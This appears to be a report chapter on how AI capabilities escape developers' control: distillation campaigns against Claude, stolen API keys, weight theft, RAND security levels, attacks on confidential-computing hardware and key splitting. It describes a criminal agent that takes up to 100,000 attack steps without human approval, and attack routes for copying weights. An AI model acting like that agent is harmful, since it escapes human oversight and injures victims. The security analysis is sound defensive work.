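| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba (April to June) | Almost 25,000 | More than 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
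| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 282 |

A programmer who uses Claude for work could send 26 requests in a morning. A daily limit low enough to stop Alibaba, Xiaomi or Moonshot would therefore have made the service useless to many honest customers. Zhipu's accounts were much busier, but a company could avoid attention by spreading the same work over more accounts.

Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong together, such as a shared proxy service, and tries to find the organisation behind them. It banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts in that group were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

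In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This total overlaps with the figure in the letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. If the exchanges in the letter were spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million of them took place after 1 May. That leaves about 128 million for the eight weeks after 5 June, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before.

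This rate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. Alibaba may have expanded the campaign after June, Anthropic may have later discovered more of the earlier accounts, or both. Either way, the campaign continued for weeks after Anthropic complained to the Senate.

A small group of plotters would need far fewer answers than this. A few dozen accounts might be enough to write propaganda or plan a hacking operation, and so few would be harder to distinguish from ordinary customers.

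### Stolen keys

A company that builds software on a closed model receives an API key, a secret code that lets its programs send requests and bills them to its account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model as if they were that company. The provider has already checked the real customer, so its identity checks do little to stop the thief until someone notices unusual activity.

According to Anthropic, one thief used a stolen key for about three weeks, during which he attacked other organisations, including a French retail chain. He was one of several suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment.

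In October 2026, the security company Symantec published evidence of how actively criminals look for this kind of access. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most of the requests came from people searching for AI services, trying stolen keys or looking for files that might contain passwords.

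One group sent the decoy the full instructions for an AI agent that carries out cyberattacks. The agent uses a hijacked model to find new targets, break into them, and steal databases and passwords. Its instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It was also supposed to collect any AI keys it found, which could give the group access to more models.

According to Symantec, the hijackers stay anonymous, avoid bans and leave their victims to pay for the computing. Some victims run a model on their own server and have left it open to the internet. No AI company monitors the requests to such a model, and the attacker can continue until the owner notices.

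The 127,000 requests were attempts, so we can't infer from them how often hijackers succeed against real services. The group with the agent wanted to mine cryptocurrency on its victims' computers and had no apparent political aim. Still, plotters could use the same method for a short operation, such as breaking into a ministry's network in the weeks before a coup. A stolen key is much less suitable for a surveillance system that has to run for years, because the owner will eventually see the bill and cancel the key.

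### Copying a model's abilities

A company can use distillation to permanently acquire some of a model's abilities. It sends the model, called the teacher, a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones.

The student learns by predicting the teacher's answer one piece of text at a time. If it gives the correct next piece a probability p, its error is −log p (using natural logarithms). The error is 4.6 when p is 1% and 0.7 when p is 50%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over millions of examples. This gradually makes the student more like the teacher, without the company needing to see the teacher's weights.

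Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors who distill its models secretly and without permission. Many of them want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, because a student model learns more from the steps of a solution than from the result alone. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of this reasoning and encrypts the original, but several companies have found ways to recover some of it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers at the security company Xint move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

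A student acquires only some of the teacher's abilities. It learns from the answers its makers have collected, so it may do badly on tasks those answers did not prepare it for. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that companies which depend on distillation are building on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He expects copying to become harder as American companies get better at detecting it, but they would have to get much better at this than they were in the summer of 2026.

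Anthropic is more worried about how much ability distillation does transfer. In its experiments, a model trained on another model's answers could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when those answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic says this happens because general reasoning improves performance on almost every task. It has published few details of these experiments and wants the government to act against distillation, so independent researchers should repeat them.

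A student model trained on Claude's answers does not get Claude's filters and monitoring, because those run on Anthropic's side. The student may not refuse harmful requests either, since anyone collecting answers for training can leave out the refusals. The student's developer can add safeguards, but no outsider can force it to.

Distillation requires a capable model to start from, a lot of computing power and skilled engineers. Companies such as Alibaba have all three. A colonel planning a coup has none of them, but could use a company's distilled model if it published the weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi.

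American intelligence and security agencies now support Anthropic's main accusation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had been copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

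That phrase may be too strong. Alibaba and the others have their own researchers, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability came from copying. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

The volume of copying has grown despite the bans. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges to five Chinese companies, over periods of two weeks to three months. Better detection could explain part of the increase.

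The law may not help much. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model over the internet does not count as exporting it. Congress could change this, and he mentioned a bill waiting in committee. In its April memo, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, but Lawfare found these measures underwhelming.

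Withholding a model from ordinary customers has worked better so far. Anthropic has not detected any attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. To copy either model, a competitor would have to get answers through an approved organisation or steal the weights.

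## Can model weights be protected from theft?

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the model itself, beyond the developer's control, rather than the imperfect imitation that a company could make by distilling it. Developers can probably keep their weights from amateurs and many criminals, but none has shown that it could stop a determined attempt by a leading state to steal them.

### A file that many people have to use

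Weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would still need suitable hardware and the model's architecture, the design for how the weights fit together, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

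Developers cannot lock model weights away, because a computer must load them to run the model. A popular model has to run on many machines at once to serve its customers. Researchers also need the weights to study the model and train it further, and some customers run a copy in their own buildings. Each copy is another target for thieves, who can duplicate the weights without removing them, so the owner may not notice the theft.

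Model weights are easier to protect because the files are large. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most employees also don't need direct access to the weights, because they can query the model or start a training run through software that doesn't give them the file.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could protect the weights only by cutting that number to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

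### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. An attacker can exploit a software flaw, steal a password, break the system that checks passwords, or bypass it by finding a less secure copy of the weights. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI, for example by writing a prompt that causes a model to run their code. Other methods include tapping a cable, entering a building, tampering with a supplier's product, and bribing an employee.

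Attackers have already used most of these methods in the real world, and some are cheap. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives its owner remote control of a computer. RAND also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Few companies plan for these, but a plotter with soldiers could attempt them.

A company that is very good at stopping hackers may still lose its weights to a bribed employee. RAND therefore describes whole sets of measures, each meant to stop a particular class of attacker by every likely route. It defines the classes by the people, time and money available for one operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use the same five classes:

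| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit, outside security reviews |
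| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Tightly controlled access through software that makes copying hard, monitoring for insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
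| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers of defence |

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insider attacks, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations a year on the scale that SL4 addresses, but only a handful on the scale that SL5 addresses.

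The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lists for the top two levels are therefore informed guesses, and no company has tested a full SL5 system against a real attack.

Whether someone who wants to control a country can get a stolen model depends largely on who will help him. A few officers plotting in secret might be able to hire criminals, whom SL3 would probably stop. A ruler with a first-rate intelligence service could get past SL3. A colonel with no hackers could still receive a stolen model from a foreign government that wanted his coup to succeed, so a developer that fears coups abroad also has to worry about thieves who would pass on a copy.

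RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them at home.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, or eight bits. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time needed to copy it over a network is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

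| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years |

At the highest of these speeds, a thief could copy the weights in one evening, but at 1 megabit per second he would have to go unnoticed for three months. A developer can therefore gain a lot of time to detect a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

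*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a limit on outgoing data central to its plan for reaching SL5. It calls for hardware to enforce this limit, so that it works even if undetected hackers control the software. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data.

An attacker can weaken this defence by waiting. Three months is not long for an intelligence service, and RAND notes that most intrusions by the most skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Against such a group, the limit would have to be much closer to 10 kilobits per second than to 1 megabit per second.

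The thief can also cut the copying time from 93 days to 46 by first compressing each parameter to half a byte, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. With ten separate connections that each allow 1 megabit per second, he could copy the full file in nine days. The bandwidth limit doesn't protect copies outside the restricted area. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

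Honest customers create a harder problem because the model's answers to them have to leave too. If each customer receives 400 characters of text (3,200 bits) a second, a connection of 1 megabit per second could serve about 300 customers at once. A million simultaneous customers would need 3.2 gigabits per second, and a thief who could use all that capacity would copy the terabyte in about 42 minutes.

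These customer figures are invented, but they show why the limit suits a model that only the developer's own staff use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave. To reduce that output, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning before sending an answer, or sending out only a summary of an experiment's results. A less capable model outside the restricted area could also carry out plans that the protected model wrote.

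Finally, someone could carry the data out. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so the SL5 plan also requires guards, searches and a ban on personal devices. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing data. Some called the limits incredibly useful and easy to live with, but others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Both groups could be right, because a limit that is practical for a secret research model may be impossible for a popular chatbot.

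### How well protected are the leading developers?

Companies do not publish security levels that outsiders have checked. In May 2025, Thiergart, who leads a task force on SL5 with Philip Reiner, estimated from her dealings with leading developers that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, while others were much lower. She is well placed to judge, but her estimate was informal, and the companies may have improved since then.

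If she was right, a capable intelligence service could probably have stolen the weights of most leading models that spring. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's framework, similarly concluded that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. RAND had said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

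The companies' promises were modest too. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. He says companies promise so little because they bear only part of the harm if someone steals their models, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind a competitor that does not.

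The SL5 standard is the most detailed public plan for protecting model weights better. The task force behind it published a preliminary draft in March 2026 and updated it in June. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, special hardware and trained staff.

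Under the plan, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave must be inside a single building and belongs to a larger network with no internet connection. Any link between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. People enter the most secure areas through double doors that admit one person at a time. The task force also wants chips that encrypt data themselves, but says current commercial chips do not meet all its requirements.

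Under these rules, a developer that trains one model across several sites would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives, which might make such training impractical. A company also could not sell access to a model over the internet from inside the isolated network. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could keep offering a model to users at all under SL5.

The standard is therefore best suited to a model that a company keeps for its own research. Its main example is a developer close to fully automating AI research, which is also when Forethought expects a small lead to grow fastest. But Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could be developed before the buildings it requires are ready.

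The task force does not know whether a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without the government's help. It also doubts that current methods can detect data that a skilled attacker has altered to sabotage a model. And it is unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which suggests that the companies take the problem seriously but does not commit them to implementing the draft. Nevo thinks that a secure data centre for the most advanced AI is unlikely to be built without government support, and that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

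Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's AI law requires SL4 or SL5. The EU Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Under a voluntary code of practice, their defences should cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which roughly corresponds to SL3. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

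### The thefts that outsiders know about

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had given the weights to outsiders and relied on them not to pass the file on. Neither leak involved hacking. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model close to GPT-4 in performance.

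RAND counts these as one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Thieves have more to gain from later models, but few more cases have become public. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article in French translation, that few thefts of weights are known, while many cases of distillation have been reported.

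At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile group to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

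The clearest recent loss of weights came from a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Hackers broke into it twice in October 2026. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that the first intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts, and in some cases accessed datasets and partly built AI models.

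The second attack began at an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks's machines. On 24 October, the intruders used the provider to enter Fireworks's development systems and gained access to tens of thousands of files. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks said in a statement on 9 November that the compromised information included model weights.

Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, so the weights were probably from customers' adapted versions of public models, not from a leading closed model. The thieves may not have wanted the weights. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that Fireworks suspects a financial motive, perhaps a plan to sell stolen access to AI models. The breaches are still a warning to any developer that lets another company host its weights, because that company may depend on a supplier the developer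 has never checked.

A victim can also take a long time to learn what it has lost. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on the day of the second attack. But when it told partners about unauthorised access on 2 November, it thought only artificial test data was involved, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). It did not confirm the list of compromised data until 8 November, fifteen days after the attack.

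An intelligence service would try much harder to hide. It has no reason to publish a stolen model, and the developer might prefer not to tell customers and investors about a theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. If each theft independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none after five thefts (0.9^5 = 0.59). The one in ten is an invented figure, though RAND's interviews suggest that the true share of thefts by leading states that become public could be lower.

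The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against theft by people who would publish or sell the weights than by people who would keep them secret. Outsiders would probably have noticed if criminals were selling the weights of a leading closed model or an angry employee had posted them online.

Judging by their distillation campaigns, the main Chinese companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. Alibaba would have had little reason to collect Claude's answers through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts if it already had Claude's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A Chinese intelligence service might still have had the weights and kept them from the companies.

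### Research secrets that fit into a conversation

Someone who cannot steal a model may be able to steal the knowledge needed to build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient way to train a model or a new method of choosing its training data.

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent the theft of training methods. A connection slow enough to make stealing a terabyte take 93 days could send a ten-kilobyte description of a training method in less than a tenth of a second. The thief may not even need a connection. According to experts at a RAND workshop, some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

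The same insight may exist in a program, a set of slides and several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal insights. Six are additions to RAND's framework, including reading a researcher's screen over his shoulder, learning secrets from former employees and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the 44, because these methods depend on mistakes such as an exposed password.

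The experts worried most about insiders. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. A researcher who moves to a competitor could also take ideas from memory, without copying any documents.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower security levels, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At higher levels, it keeps formal lists of who may know what, then adds encryption that separates one group's work from another's. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret groups. Staff can discuss the work only in approved places, face travel restrictions and might live on site.

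Few AI researchers would accept such a life, and their work would suffer because good ideas often come from combining different fields. Thiergart thinks that the strict separation used in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She adds that government security clearances are too slow for the industry, and that many of its technical staff are foreigners whom it cannot replace. Most experts at the RAND workshop accepted that strong protection is needed and that its cost is high, but they disagreed about when it would be worth it.

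Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different attackers. A junta with enough chips could use a stolen model immediately, but it would have little use for stolen source code or a better training method. A large state or a rival AI company could use the method in every model it built afterwards. This could reduce the leading developer's advantage, and with it the danger that only the developer's own executives would have the most capable AI.

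Secrecy within the company can increase that danger. If each employee understands only one part of a model, fewer people can notice that a chief executive has given it a secret loyalty.

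## What can encryption protect, and what can it not?

A thief who copies an encrypted file of weights also needs the key, a secret number without which the file looks like random data. The developer therefore has to guard a short key as well as a terabyte of weights. Encryption works very well while the weights are stored on a disk or sent between buildings, but protecting them while a computer runs the model is much harder.

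### From the disk to the chip

Suppose a developer stores a model in a rented data centre, encrypts the file, and keeps the key in a separate system, often a tamper-resistant device. Someone who steals the disk or a backup can't read it. But the people who run the key system could still read the file, and so could anyone who takes over a program that is allowed to retrieve the key.

Guessing the key is hopeless. The usual encryption method, AES-256, has about 10^77 possible keys, so a machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Encryption also takes little computing time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one processor core could encrypt up to 13.9 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte takes 72 seconds.

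When the developer sends the file to another building, the computers at the two ends agree on a temporary key that only they hold. A spy who taps the cable sees only scrambled data, but an intruder on either computer may be able to read the file. A thief can also keep an encrypted copy and wait for a chance to get the key. The developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but the old key will still open the stolen copy.

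Encryption stops protecting a model's weights when an ordinary server runs the model. If a weight is 0.7 and the input is 2, the chip has to calculate 1.4, but multiplying the encrypted form of 0.7 by 2 gives a meaningless number. The server therefore fetches the key, decrypts the file and loads readable weights into its AI chips. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights stay there for as long as the service runs and cross the server's internal connections unencrypted.

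From then on, the key no longer protects the weights. The operator's administrators could read them, as could a hacker with the same powers or someone with physical access. *Tessera* (2026) reports a test on a small Nvidia computer whose processor and AI chip share memory. An attacker with ordinary administrator rights recovered every byte of three small models' weights. Large servers are designed differently, so the test does not show that stealing a leading model would be as easy.

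### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator while the processor works on it. As Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cloud company runs the chip, but the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data. A developer could use it to run a model in somebody else's data centre as follows:

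1. The processor sets aside an isolated area that the operator's own software cannot look into.
2. It encrypts that area's memory with keys the operator never receives. Nvidia's recent AI chips extend the protection to themselves and to the connections between them.
3. When the software in the area starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed proof is called attestation.
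4. The developer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
5. If both are correct, the developer sends the key, and the software decrypts the weights inside the isolated area.

The developer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the cloud company. It also has to trust the software it approved, because the hardware will run an approved program even if that program leaks the weights.

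The protection reduces speed only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of output on Nvidia's H100 chip, and less when the chip handled more requests at once. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% in well-configured systems, but 30–40% with some standard software settings. Training a model on eight chips was 10–13% slower.

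Encryption doesn't slow the chips' calculations, but encrypted communication adds a delay. Each command to a B200 took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In one test, a step that needed about 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long, but bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid, who report these figures, work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection was secure. If their figures hold up, the delay is a poor reason to leave a valuable model's weights readable.

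### Attacks on the hardware

The more serious doubt is whether the isolated area stays isolated. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, that records the traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a device at about $170,000.

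With it, they extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses for attestation. They could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, even in a check for Nvidia's confidential computing. A dishonest data centre that did this might persuade a developer to send it the key that decrypts a model's weights.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its product does not cover physical attacks. According to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position and told the researchers that a software update could not change how its existing chips encrypt memory. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

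In a later and even cheaper attack, described in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device built from $159 worth of parts to make a processor accept old data as current. An attacker would need control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device. On Intel machines, the researchers read another user's protected memory and forged an attestation. Intel's stricter memory setting prevented the reading but not the forgery. The effect on AMD machines was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both manufacturers again said that they do not promise to stop physical attacks.

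This answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a well-guarded cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but less reassuring for a developer whose model runs in a country where the government might want a copy. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could get to the machine.

Some attacks need no physical access at all. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describe two from early 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two more from November. All four broke the protection on AMD's server processors:

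| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the researchers achieved | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | The host server | Running their own code in a protected area; recovering a private key | Rated it medium severity; issued updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | The host server and its start-up software | Reading and changing protected memory; forging attestations | Issued updates |
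| Mior | The host server, its start-up software and a device such as a graphics card | Reading and changing protected memory; forging attestations | Listed an update dated August 2026, with another planned for December |
| Skyfall | The host server | Recovering a disk-encryption key | Listed an update dated August 2026, with another planned for November |

AMD treats these as flaws to repair, because its product is supposed to resist a hostile host. A developer can then refuse to send its key to any machine without the repairs. This works only if the machine accurately reports which updates it has. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind an older AMD chip's attestation keys. Someone with that secret could probably make an outdated machine appear up to date.

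Even a genuine attestation does not prove where a machine is. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. He tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

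These were demonstrations by researchers, who mostly recovered keys and test data. None reported stealing a leading AI model. Confidential computing should still stop many hackers who break into a host server, if the developer insists on current updates. It gives much weaker protection against an organisation that owns the building and has skilled engineers.

Encryption is most dependable in a data centre that the developer, or someone it trusts, already guards. Chuang and colleagues suggest sending secrets only to processors known to be in safe places. Nevo wants the US government to fund better confidential computing and anti-tamper hardware, partly to protect AI systems from insiders who are allowed to touch the machines.

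### Computing without readable weights

Mathematics can hide the weights without relying on a sealed area of a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. RSA, an old encryption method, shows how this is possible. In its simplest form, it encrypts a number by raising it to a fixed power e and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number. Leaving the remainder aside:

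a^e × b^e = (a × b)^e

Multiplying the encrypted forms of a and b thus gives the encrypted form of their product without revealing either number to the computer. Modern methods also allow addition, and the two operations together can approximate everything a language model does. But each calculation adds a little random error to the encrypted numbers, and the computer must regularly run a slow procedure to remove it.

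*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to run a short encrypted text through BERT-base, a language model with only 110 million parameters. Without encryption, this takes roughly a hundredth of a second, which is about 60,000 times faster. *THOR* encrypts only the customer's text and leaves the model's weights readable on the server. Encrypting the weights as well would make the calculation slower.

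Multi-party computation divides each weight into random-looking pieces and gives them to different operators. For example, one operator might hold 5.2 and another −4.5, which add up to the weight 0.7. If the input is 2, each operator multiplies its piece by 2, and the results, 10.4 and −9.0, add up to the correct answer, 1.4, without either operator seeing the weight. The operators must exchange large numbers of messages to perform other steps in a language model, or to keep the input secret too.

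*PUMA* (Dong, Lu et al., 2023) ran a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama this way on three servers. It took about five minutes to produce each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word, so a 500-word answer would have taken more than two days. An ordinary AI chip produces a token in a few hundredths of a second, roughly 10,000 times faster.

These results are two and three years old, and newer methods are probably faster. But even if PUMA were a hundred times faster, a customer would wait half an hour for 500 words. For now, these methods suit small models and calculations worth waiting for. Multi-party computation also fails if the operators collude. Two of PUMA's three operators could rebuild the weights together, so a government that could order two of them to do so could get the model.

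### Splitting the key

A developer can use the same idea to protect the key itself. This takes far less computation because nobody has to run a model on the pieces. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among several people so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 42 and any two officers of a company should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 42 + 7x. It gives one officer the point (1, 49), another the point (2, 56) and a third the point (3, 63). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42. A single point is consistent with every possible key, so one officer cannot work out the key alone. To require three officers, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine.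 Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers and arithmetic based on remainders.

Suppose each officer has a 5% chance of being willing to betray the company. If one officer holds the whole key, the risk is 5%. If five officers hold pieces and any three can recover the key, the chance that at least three are willing is only about 0.1%. The company can also lose two of the pieces without losing its model.

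The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the officers decide independently. Five people who report to the same chief executive may all follow the same order, so the real protection could be much weaker. Giving some of the pieces to people the chief executive cannot dismiss would help.

The officers also have to put the key together somewhere, and if they use an ordinary laptop, whoever controls that laptop gets the whole key. Once a server has loaded the weights, an engineer with enough access can copy them without asking the officers. Splitting the key therefore works best with confidential computing, so that the officers release the key only to a machine that has proved what software it is running.

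### Whose decisions encryption enforces

All these methods enforce the decisions of whoever controls the key. If those people are malicious, as a company's leaders might be, encryption will shut out everyone who might have stopped them. Better hardware does not help, because it will decrypt the weights for any software they approve.

Encryption also does not stop an authorised customer from misusing a model. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance system did not need Claude's weights, because Claude answered his requests. Confidential computing could make such a customer harder to catch. If it hides his requests from the provider's staff, they cannot check them for misuse unless the developer has built monitoring into the protected software.

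A developer also cannot use encryption to recover a model that is already public. RAND points out that securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. After the Llama leak, Meta could not have taken the model back from anyone by encrypting its own copies.

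## Can AI code or weights be withheld once they are public?

Someone who regrets publishing an AI program or model can delete the original and stop improving it. The developer of Artex, the agent framework that hackers probably used against several US agencies in November 2026, had done both a month earlier. By then other people had copies, which they kept using.

### Artex after its withdrawal

Artex is a tool for penetration testing, which means finding a network's weak points by attacking it with the owner's permission. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents plan the attack, run hacking tools and write up what they find. Artex doesn't include an AI model, so the user has to connect one.

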